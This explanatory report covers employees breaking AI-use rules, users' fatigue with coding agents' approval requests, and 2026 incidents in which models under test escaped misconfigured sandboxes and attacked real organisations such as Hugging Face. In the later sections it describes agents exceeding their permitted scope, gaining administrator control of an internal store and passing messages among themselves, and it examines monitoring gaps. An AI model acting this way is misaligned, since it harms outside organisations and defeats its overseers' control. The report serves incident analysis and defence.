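An employer can restrict which AI tools staff use, what data they enter, and which accounts they use. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) let employees use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with publicly available information (Boyce, 2024, *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*). In 2025 it barred most staff from those tools altogether. More narrowly, a company that pays for a business version of a chatbot, with a contract on how the provider handles its data, may forbid staff to use the same chatbot through a personal account.

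Employees get round these rules with personal accounts and their own phones, which the employer's software usually can't monitor. They also paste confidential text into tools that the employer has approved only for other material.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, also discusses AI features built into software the employer already uses. Suppose a company approves a video-call program and a later update adds a button that summarises meetings. An employee who presses it may send a confidential conversation to a supplier the company never assessed. In Reason's terms, this is a mistake, because the employee believes the whole program is approved.

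Unsanctioned use now also includes agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain that an agent on an employee's laptop acts with that employee's privileges and can leave behind unapproved scripts and other small tools. Some agents use a model stored on the laptop, so the employer can't spot them by watching for connections to an AI company. Canale and Soulis argue that the number of unapproved tools will grow exponentially if these tools produce new ones faster than the employer removes them. To use invented figures, if every ten tools lead to five more each year and the employer removes three, the total doubles in about four years. Canale and Soulis argue only about the conditions for such growth and don't give a measured rate.

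### Samsung's leak in 2023

Samsung's leak in early 2023 began with permitted use of ChatGPT. The company had allowed engineers to use it to help fix source code, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. One engineer uploaded confidential code to check it for errors.

On 1 May 2023 Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions that it was banning AI tools on company computers, tablets and phones, and on its internal networks. It feared that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users, according to Gurman (2023), in *Samsung bans employees from using AI after spotting ChatGPT data leak*. For personal devices it relied on staff to obey, asking them not to enter company information into AI tools and warning that they could lose their jobs if they did.

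Samsung described the ban as temporary and was building its own AI tools for translation, summarising documents and writing software. Its chip division restricted outside tools without banning them completely. In a company survey the month before the ban, 65 per cent of respondents said generative AI posed a security risk. An employee can believe this and still think one upload will do no harm.

### What permission did the acting head of CISA have?

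On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA defends US government networks and publishes guidance on insider threats. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", according to The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT*. The uploads set off automated alerts, and senior officials at DHS, CISA's parent department, reviewed the matter in August. They have not announced their findings.

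In May 2025 DHS cut off employees' access to all commercial AI tools because it suspected some employees of using them with sensitive data, according to a Reuters report summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Gottumukkala arrived at CISA that month and obtained special permission to use ChatGPT.

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said the acting director "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen points out in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception* that Politico's sources date some of the alerts to the first week of August. The two accounts conflict, and if the sources are right, he may have used ChatGPT after the exception ended.

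Gottumukkala therefore had permission to use the tool, but whether he broke a rule depends on whether he also had permission to give it those documents, which is still unclear. An unnamed official told Politico that Gottumukkala had forced CISA to give him ChatGPT "and then he abused it", but this is one colleague's opinion. In a letter to Gottumukkala on 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for the reasons for the exception, its limits and any guidance that came with it. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

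DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which could hold such documents. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) told members of the Coast Guard, another part of DHS, that they could use DHSChat for material marked "for official use only". CISA has not said whether Gottumukkala could use DHSChat or why he needed ChatGPT instead.

### How many employees break the rules?

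The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is probably the best survey. It covers 32,352 employees in 47 countries, and the researchers matched most national samples to the population by age, gender and region. They do not appear to have published a successor in 2026.

The survey asked people who use AI at work how often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Thirteen per cent said rarely and 31 per cent said sometimes or more often, so the published figure of 44 per cent includes people who did it only once. It also excludes the 27 per cent of employees who never intentionally use AI at work, so rule-breakers make up about 32 per cent of all employees.

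Even so, the true figure may be higher. The researchers warn that people may hide bad conduct even in an anonymous survey. Others can't report a breach because they don't know the rules, and 56 per cent of AI users had used a tool at work without knowing whether it was allowed. The survey also asked only about intentional use, so it probably missed some use of AI features built into other software.

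Companies that sell security products have the opposite incentive. IBM reported in 2025 that one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, but it studied only organisations that had been breached. Those with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Some of that difference may have other causes, since a company that has lost track of its AI tools has probably neglected other things too.

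Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78 per cent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits from evidence that employees want them. The figure also doesn't measure rule-breaking, since many employers had no rule against staff bringing their own tools.

Less careful sources report much higher figures. *Dream machine* (2026), on the creative industries, says that 88 to 89 per cent of staff used AI daily by the end of 2025, and that 71 to 80 per cent of those users had no approval. By comparison, the Melbourne survey found that 17 per cent of employees used AI daily in 2024, and a Gallup poll published around the time of the CISA story found that 12 per cent of American adults used it daily at work. *Dream machine* also claims that 52 per cent of workers won't admit to using AI at work even when asked directly, but this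 would be difficult to measure with a survey, which relies on workers' own answers.

### Do bans make people upload more?

In the Melbourne survey, 67 per cent of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI had uploaded company information to a public tool. The share was 56 per cent where a policy guided its use, and 33 per cent where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but warn that their data can't show cause and effect.

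The comparison may mislead because it leaves out people who obey a ban by not using AI at all. The table shows how this could happen in two companies of 1,000 people, using upload rates from the survey and invented numbers of AI users.

| | No policy | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI | 700 | 200 |
| Share of them who upload company information | 33% | 67% |
| Employees who upload company information | 231 | 134 |

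In this example the ban cuts the number of people who upload company information by over 40 per cent, although the rate among the remaining users doubles. Bans do seem to keep some people from using AI. Of the employees who never used it at work, 14 per cent said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. Uploads may also lead to bans, since companies such as Samsung impose a ban after somebody has uploaded something.

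Only 6 per cent of respondents reported a ban, so the 67 per cent figure also comes from a small part of the sample. The survey shows that many people break bans, but we can't tell from it whether they would have uploaded more without one.

### Why people ignore security rules

Researchers were studying why employees break security rules long before those rules covered AI. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse looked at how office workers dealt with passwords. They found that people who had to keep track of several frequently changing passwords, more than they could reasonably remember, wrote them down or chose weak ones. Many also knew little about the threats because nobody had explained them. Security departments tended to blame carelessness.

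For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks to themselves, and that each person will put only limited effort into security. Once employees have used up this "compliance budget", they start to ignore rules.

Employees have a limited budget of effort for security, and every rule uses some of it. Suppose an employee will tolerate 15 minutes of security work a day, and passwords and other checks already take eight. A new AI rule that takes ten minutes puts her three minutes over, so she may ignore it even if she thinks it sensible. Her employer could make room by dropping a less useful rule. Beautement and colleagues recommend saving the budget for the areas where compliance matters most. Seventeen interviews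 can't show how much effort a typical employee will make, but the idea explains why a reasonable rule can fail in a company that already has too many.

*Comply or die is dead*, which analyses 126 employees' reasons for not complying, also points to a conflict between security and productive work. Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Sasse (2014) used interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company to describe what they called "shadow security", in which staff who care about security but think they can't follow the official policy devise their own precautions. With AI, such an employee might delete a customer's name before pasting a complaint into a public chatbot. The remaining details may still identify the customer, but this is safer than pasting everything. An employer that punishes this employee the same way as a careless colleague won't learn why the official rule didn't work.

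Obeying the same ban can also be far harder for one employee than for another. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some of the eight whose employers disallowed AI used it secretly. One interviewee described being unable to press a series of buttons to find a message in a meeting's chat while colleagues waited. Another, who sometimes supervises colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to their use of AI when they used it responsibly and it seemed to improve their work.

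### Ten minutes a day against a small risk

Suppose a rule forbids an employee to use a public chatbot that would save her ten minutes a day. Over 220 working days, she loses almost 37 hours by obeying it. If she values her time at $30 an hour, that is $1,100 a year. If caught breaking the rule, she would lose her job, which she values at $30,000, but the chance of being caught is only 1 per cent a year. Her expected loss from breaking the rule is therefore $300 a year.

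| What the employer does | Yearly cost of obeying | Expected yearly penalty for disobeying | Cheaper for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | $1,100 | $300 | Disobeying |
| Raises the chance of catching her to 4% | $1,100 | $1,200 | Obeying |
| Approves a tool that is only two minutes a day slower | $220 | $300 | Obeying |

The employer may still be right to have the rule. If her uploads carry a one in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that costs the company $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, which is more than the time she saves is worth. She ignores most of that loss because she wouldn't have to pay it.

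Few people do this calculation, and many would never risk their job to save ten minutes. But an employee late with a report notices the ten minutes every day and may never have met anyone who was caught. The employer could quadruple the detection rate, but that takes a lot of monitoring, and employees may switch to their own phones. The approved tool removes most of the reason for breaking the rule. It is probably the better choice when many employees need AI, although the company has to pay for it.

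### Which measures work?

There is only indirect evidence on how well bans, approved tools, training and blocking each prevent unsanctioned AI use, because nobody seems to have published a trial comparing them. A large company could run one by giving an approved tool to half its departments first and counting uploads to public tools in both halves.

The case against bans relies heavily on the Melbourne comparison and on modelling. Canale and Soulis cite a model of employees bringing their own AI to work, in which a ban leaves almost as much risk as the baseline approach. That result depends on what the model's designers assumed about how people react to a ban.

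Approved tools don't always replace public ones. In the Melbourne survey, 42 per cent of AI users had tools from their employer and 70 per cent used free public tools, so at least 12 per cent used public tools even though they had their employer's. DHS had given DHSChat to about 19,000 headquarters employees and some pilot users by December 2024, but five months later it still suspected staff of putting sensitive data into commercial tools. Some of those staff may not have had DHSChat. Others may have found it worse than the commercial tools, which would have left them with the same reason to break the rule.

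Training should help people who don't know the rules. Fewer than half of the employees in the Melbourne survey had received any training or education in AI. But training can't do much for someone who knows the rule and thinks following it takes too much time. A researcher at University College London notes in *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) that employees may not adopt the security behaviour their organisations advise. Training also takes time, and if employees resent it, it may use up some of the effort they would otherwise put into following the rules.

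Technical detection has been measured better, though only in a small laboratory test. Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for agents on Windows computers and tried it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary workloads. Two simpler methods that looked only at how programs behaved wrongly flagged every harmless program that acted like an agent but connected to a service without AI. Their program flagged none of these and found every agent in most of its five runs.

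The program was less reliable with an agent that was active only now and then, which it detected in about one scan in three. It scans every hour, so if each scan had an independent one in three chance, it would find such an agent within eight hours about 96 per cent of the time. Real scans aren't fully independent, because whatever hides an agent from one scan may also hide it from the next. When the program finds an agent, it shows the user a notice they have to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything. This suits people who didn't know they were breaking a rule, but someone determined to continue can dismiss the notice and carry on.

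Blocking a tool stops more people on the employer's own machines, but they can still use it on a personal phone. Employers also have to make exceptions for people with a good reason to use a blocked tool. Coyer's *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* reports that CISA's acting director used ChatGPT under an exception to the agency's default block. Officials learned of his uploads through alerts, but the alerts didn't keep the files inside the government. When granting an exception, an employer could still block documents with a confidentiality label, though that wouldn't catch text pasted without the label.

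### Data that should never go in

Supporters of bans can rightly reply that some data are too dangerous to share, however much time sharing them would save. For example, a police officer who pastes informants' names into a public chatbot saves a few minutes but exposes the informants to a danger they never agreed to.

It justifies banning certain data from outside tools, which is much narrower than banning AI for all work. The ban also has to reduce uploads. If officers respond by using their own phones, the names are no safer and the employer is less likely to find out. For the most sensitive material, an organisation can use computers with no internet connection in rooms where phones are forbidden, so that safety doesn't depend on how much effort each person makes.

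Employees can put other sensitive data into a tool that their employer has approved for that data. The US Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists three government chatbots and the kinds of data allowed in each. All three accept material designated "for official use only", but DHSChat is the only one listed for personal information and sensitive law-enforcement material. The guide describes the permitted data almost entirely in abbreviations, such as CUI, LES and SSI, so a user in a hurry could easily choose the wrong chatbot.

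## How do habit and careless set-up undo the limits on AI agents?

An employee using a chatbot decides what to paste into it, but an agent opens files and runs commands by itself, so its users have to decide beforehand what it may do. They can run it in a sandbox with no route to the internet or the company's other systems. They can give it narrow credentials, such as a login that can read one database but not change it. They can also make it ask for approval before it does anything risky.

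All of these limits need continuing attention. An engineer has to close the sandbox and check that it is still closed after somebody changes the set-up. An administrator has to withdraw a login when the job ends. A user has to read each request for approval before clicking "approve", or the request gives no protection.

### What users do with requests for approval

Until August 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and blamed "approval fatigue".

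A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, approves around 99 per cent of the requests it receives. A careful person might approve nearly as many.

Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 people, hired through a research firm, did programming work in a test environment. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Participants refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions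 in place of the user.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have got past both. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than a programmer who is. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because an agent that rarely stops to ask can do more paid work.

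Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval requests. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more it recurs without consequence. Long before agents existed, researchers reported that people who had dismissed many harmless computer security warnings stopped reading them. Agents make the problem worse because a programmer may receive hundreds of similar requests a day and has to approve each one before the work can continue.

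Habituation can't be the whole explanation, since the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some probably didn't understand what they were approving. Trębacz and colleagues list both fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons Codex users approve commands without grasping the consequences. Fewer requests would help tired users but wouldn't help those who can't understand the commands.

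Many users turn off the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point told the agent to stop asking about commands or had bypassed its permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Others write a rule that approves a whole class of commands in advance. In June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of the command-line version had rules that let the agent run any program in a general-purpose language such as Python. Such a rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had the same kind of rule.

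These users have decided, once, to stop deciding. The requests had presumably exhausted what Beautement and colleagues call their compliance budget.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

People let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

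Anthropic argues that these users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupt in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely have to step in later, whereas experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Managers treat new and trusted employees in much the same way, which isn't considered negligent.

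The reply is convincing for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding what the program should do, but there is less evidence that it holds for dangerous actions. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause was that the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). "Excessive" may cover some actions that went too far, but danger does not otherwise appear among the five leading causes. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

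Heavy users may have been more confident from the start, so the figures also don't show that experience itself changed anyone. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so a user who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its API appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its figures also suggest that people can still say no when the question seems worth considering. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, though no doubt often because they prefer another approach. A sensible employer could therefore let staff supervise most work by watching and interrupting, and require their approval only for the few steps that nobody can undo.

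### Letting software do the approving

Both companies now offer automatic checking instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the gain with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue. That left three requests for a person, few enough that they might well read each one.

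In the earlier of Anthropic's two posts, auto mode's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, does not necessarily include permission to erase its history. Anthropic therefore advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on critical systems. The experiment suggests that few users review carefully, but for those who do, auto mode would be a weaker safeguard than their own review.

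Automatic approval also does nothing about a sandbox that somebody has left open.

### Tests that could reach the internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test required the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection.

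Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the connection was unintentional but adds that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Because some tests are connected and others are not, the two companies could easily have made different assumptions about a particular test.

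In one exercise, Irregular had also given its fictional company the same name as a real website. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's explanation that its staff normally check for this but missed the site, which was little known. The shared name would have been harmless on a closed network.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three incidents involved a different one. The open connection seems to have affected more than one exercise, even if the unlucky name affected only one.

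The people who ran these tests made what Reason calls a mistake, because they wrongly believed that the network was closed. It is not public whether the original fault was a slip in the settings or a misreading of what the other company wanted.

The fault lasted for months without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, only because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar problem, and found three incidents by the following day. Its first review dated the earliest incidents to April, but it later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the review had missed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

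### Who should have noticed?

Anthropic says either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find incidents this rare. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If a reviewer reads one transcript in 100, any given incident has a 99 per cent chance of being in one of the others. Monitoring every run is also hard, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things and so constantly sets off ordinary security software. Checking beforehand whether the test machine can reach the internet avoids both problems.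 An engineer can do this in about a minute by trying to open a public website, without having to know what the agent will do later.

Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, which left little time to question a set-up that had appeared to work the last time.

That spring Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. As with the contractor's login to Mythos Preview, Anthropic had protected its own systems better than its supplier's.

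Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, in which an evaluator's misconfiguration gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Meta has not confirmed a report that the model also altered that company's systems. Google has also disclosed that its AI left a test environment and attacked other systems without Google's knowledge, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The New York Times. There may have been fewer separate errors than announcements, since Irregular says that a few of its customers ran into the same fault.

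The models attacked real systems to complete their assignments, in some cases despite strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic at first described its incidents as more an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew that judgement and blamed both its operations and the models. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

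### New rules for testers

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Before resuming the tests run by outside companies, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of rules. The sandbox must have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Testers must confirm that each exercise can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible one tends to look for another way. A monitor must watch each run and stop it if the agent goes outside the permitted area.

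Anthropic now wants instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than statements such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if an engineer leaves the connection open, which would make the statement false.

Irregular disabled the affected exercise, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to write down each test's settings with the customer and to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching website at any time. The shared record would most directly address the misunderstanding Anthropic describes, if someone checks it against the actual machines.

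Extra alarms won't help if people get used to dismissing them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate all four incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators, who might therefore learn what each company believed about the connection.

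### Deadlines and warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI deliberately gave its sandboxed agents access to an internal store called Artifactory, so that they could fetch the software packages they needed without using the public internet. The store itself could reach the internet, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same login to the store instead of narrow credentials.

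Artifactory's flaws were hard to foresee, but the staff's response to the warnings that followed is easier to judge. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face gives a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Testing went on |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
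| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew of |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | Suspicious internal activity | Staff investigated and informed Hugging Face the next day |

The agents reached the internet through another flaw on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had its first sighting more than six weeks before the break-in and received an alert two weeks before it.

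The decision of 27 June is understandable up to a point, because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. But the responders had also found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, which was not part of the exercise. Stopping one run would have been a minor disruption compared with what followed. After 5 July staff acted much more firmly, though they gave themselves only two days to decide that testing was safe again.

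Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives that they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests, The New York Times reported on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The newspaper saw emails from the exchange, so the warning is well documented, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Other staff had complained for years about the company's corporate security.

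In its technical report, published a month before the article, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. Metz and Stone's main example, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, is the company's knowledge of internet access in late May. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

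Better monitoring would probably have shortened the attack, since the agents were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI noticed. It might also have caught some of the activity described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Independent research found in September that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's events, but the researchers who found the probing thought it went beyond what the company had described. On 27 June, however, a monitoring tool did raise the alarm and people traced it to its source, but the test continued. More alerts would have been of little use without someone who had the authority and time to stop a test that the company wanted to finish. OpenAI therefore plans, among other things, to centralise and strengthen its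 response to incidents.

### Had the warning signs become normal?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for it. Each safe return made it easier for them and their managers to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

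OpenAI's conduct resembles this in some ways. Its staff saw agents break the rules of their environment, nothing terrible happened, and the tests went on. But in Vaughan's account the same group of people repeatedly examined the damage and talked themselves into accepting it, whereas at OpenAI different people saw different signs. The company says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. And if The New York Times is right about the emails, executives openly put the release date ahead of extra precautions. Pressure would explain that decision without any gradual change in standards.

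OpenAI also stopped using a different internal model because it misbehaved, even though this somewhat hampered the company's own research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the company waited at least ten weeks to disclose the incident that prompted this decision. The delay reflects badly on OpenAI's openness, but the decision to stop using the model suggests that staff had not come to see such behaviour as normal.

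## Who answers in law when a restriction is broken?

An engineer who sells a model's weights to a competitor can go to prison, while a user who writes a jailbreak has probably only broken a contract. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must report stolen weights within five days, but California requires a report only when the theft leads to death or injury.

### Insiders who take secrets

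Most leading developers are American, so American law matters most to the people who get round their restrictions. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison and economic espionage with up to 15. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which they failed to do in the Ding case.

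A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights kept on a guarded server easily meet this definition. A developer that sends copies to thousands of applicants would find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps.

Criminal theft of a trade secret requires an intention to benefit somebody other than the owner economically, so an engineer who exposes a model's weights by accident has not committed it. It is less clear whether someone who posts weights online for fun has. A prosecutor could argue that everyone who downloads a free copy benefits, but no court seems to have decided this for weights. The developer can sue the leaker under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without proving such an intention, though few leakers could pay damages that cover the cost of training a leading model.

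The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is poorly suited to insiders who misuse their access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. It held that he had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to access the database and his reason for doing so didn't matter. An engineer who copies a model's weights for a rival can make the same defence if they had permission to read the weights, but not if they borrowed a colleague's login.

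The 2016 Act also protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of the law. This would cover an engineer who takes concealed test results to a regulator, if the concealment may be illegal, but not one who posts them online.

### Resellers and stolen keys

Selling stolen API keys is a crime. US law on access-device fraud covers codes that can be used to obtain services, and anyone who uses a stolen key also accesses the provider's computers without permission, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits. Microsoft relied on that act, among other laws, when it sued the Storm-2139 network.

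A reseller who opens accounts and pays for them is harder to prosecute. Wire fraud means lying to obtain money or property, and the reseller lies about the customer's identity and location. He could answer that the provider received its full price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant intended to cause financial loss, which weakens this defence. But Kousisis had obtained money, and a court would have to accept that the reseller's access to a model is also property.

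The provider can close the reseller's account and, if it can find him, sue him for breach of contract. It has a weaker claim against his customers, who may never have accepted its terms.

Trade-secret laws allow reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. A laboratory accused of distilling a developer's model could argue that it did only this. The developer could reply that the laboratory used false accounts to gain access, and that the same laws treat misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts have not yet decided between them.

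### Is a jailbreak a crime?

Breaking a provider's terms of service is rarely a crime by itself. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, for example by using a false name. A teenager who lies about her age to a chatbot risks losing her account.

A user who writes a jailbreak has a valid account and types into the provider's text box. *Van Buren* suggests that this is not hacking, because the user stays within a part of the system open to them. A prosecutor could answer that the safeguard closes off certain abilities, so defeating it is like picking a lock. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a limit must be technical or can be a written rule, and nobody seems to have tested the question in a case about a language model.

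A banned user who returns faces a greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company had broken the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its connections. A clear ban notice from an AI company could make later use illegal in the same way. But a user would have a good defence if customer service had told them to register again after 30 days, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege OpenAI did.

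Legal liability usually depends more on what people do with an AI system's answers than on whether they broke a restriction to get them. Fraud is a crime whether or not a chatbot helped, and someone who supplies a jailbreak to help a particular fraudster may be an accomplice.

### Why prosecutors rarely pursue cases across borders

Suppose a programmer in Beijing buys access to Claude from a Chinese reseller, through a server in Singapore and an account opened by a villager in Indonesia. American prosecutors may have jurisdiction because Anthropic's computers are in the United States. But they would need records from at least two other countries, and formal requests for evidence can take months. They would also struggle to get the reseller into court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China and Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. Other countries usually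 extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, and breaching Anthropic's terms may not be a crime in both.

The provider might have lost a few hundred dollars on that account. A prosecutor with limited staff will choose a defendant who is within reach and took something worth more, such as Ding, who lived in California. Even without an arrest, governments can sanction foreign organisations and companies can ask American courts to seize websites, but these measures don't stop a small reseller for long.

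### What the EU expects of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately and report serious incidents. Its code of practice sets out one way to comply. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but it must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

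The part on security, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines insider threats broadly. They include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy themselves. Signatories must:

- keep a register of every device and place where they store the weights
- set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage
- review at least every six months who and what has access
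- run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, or the systems that control access to them
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats
- test the integrity of staff from time to time.

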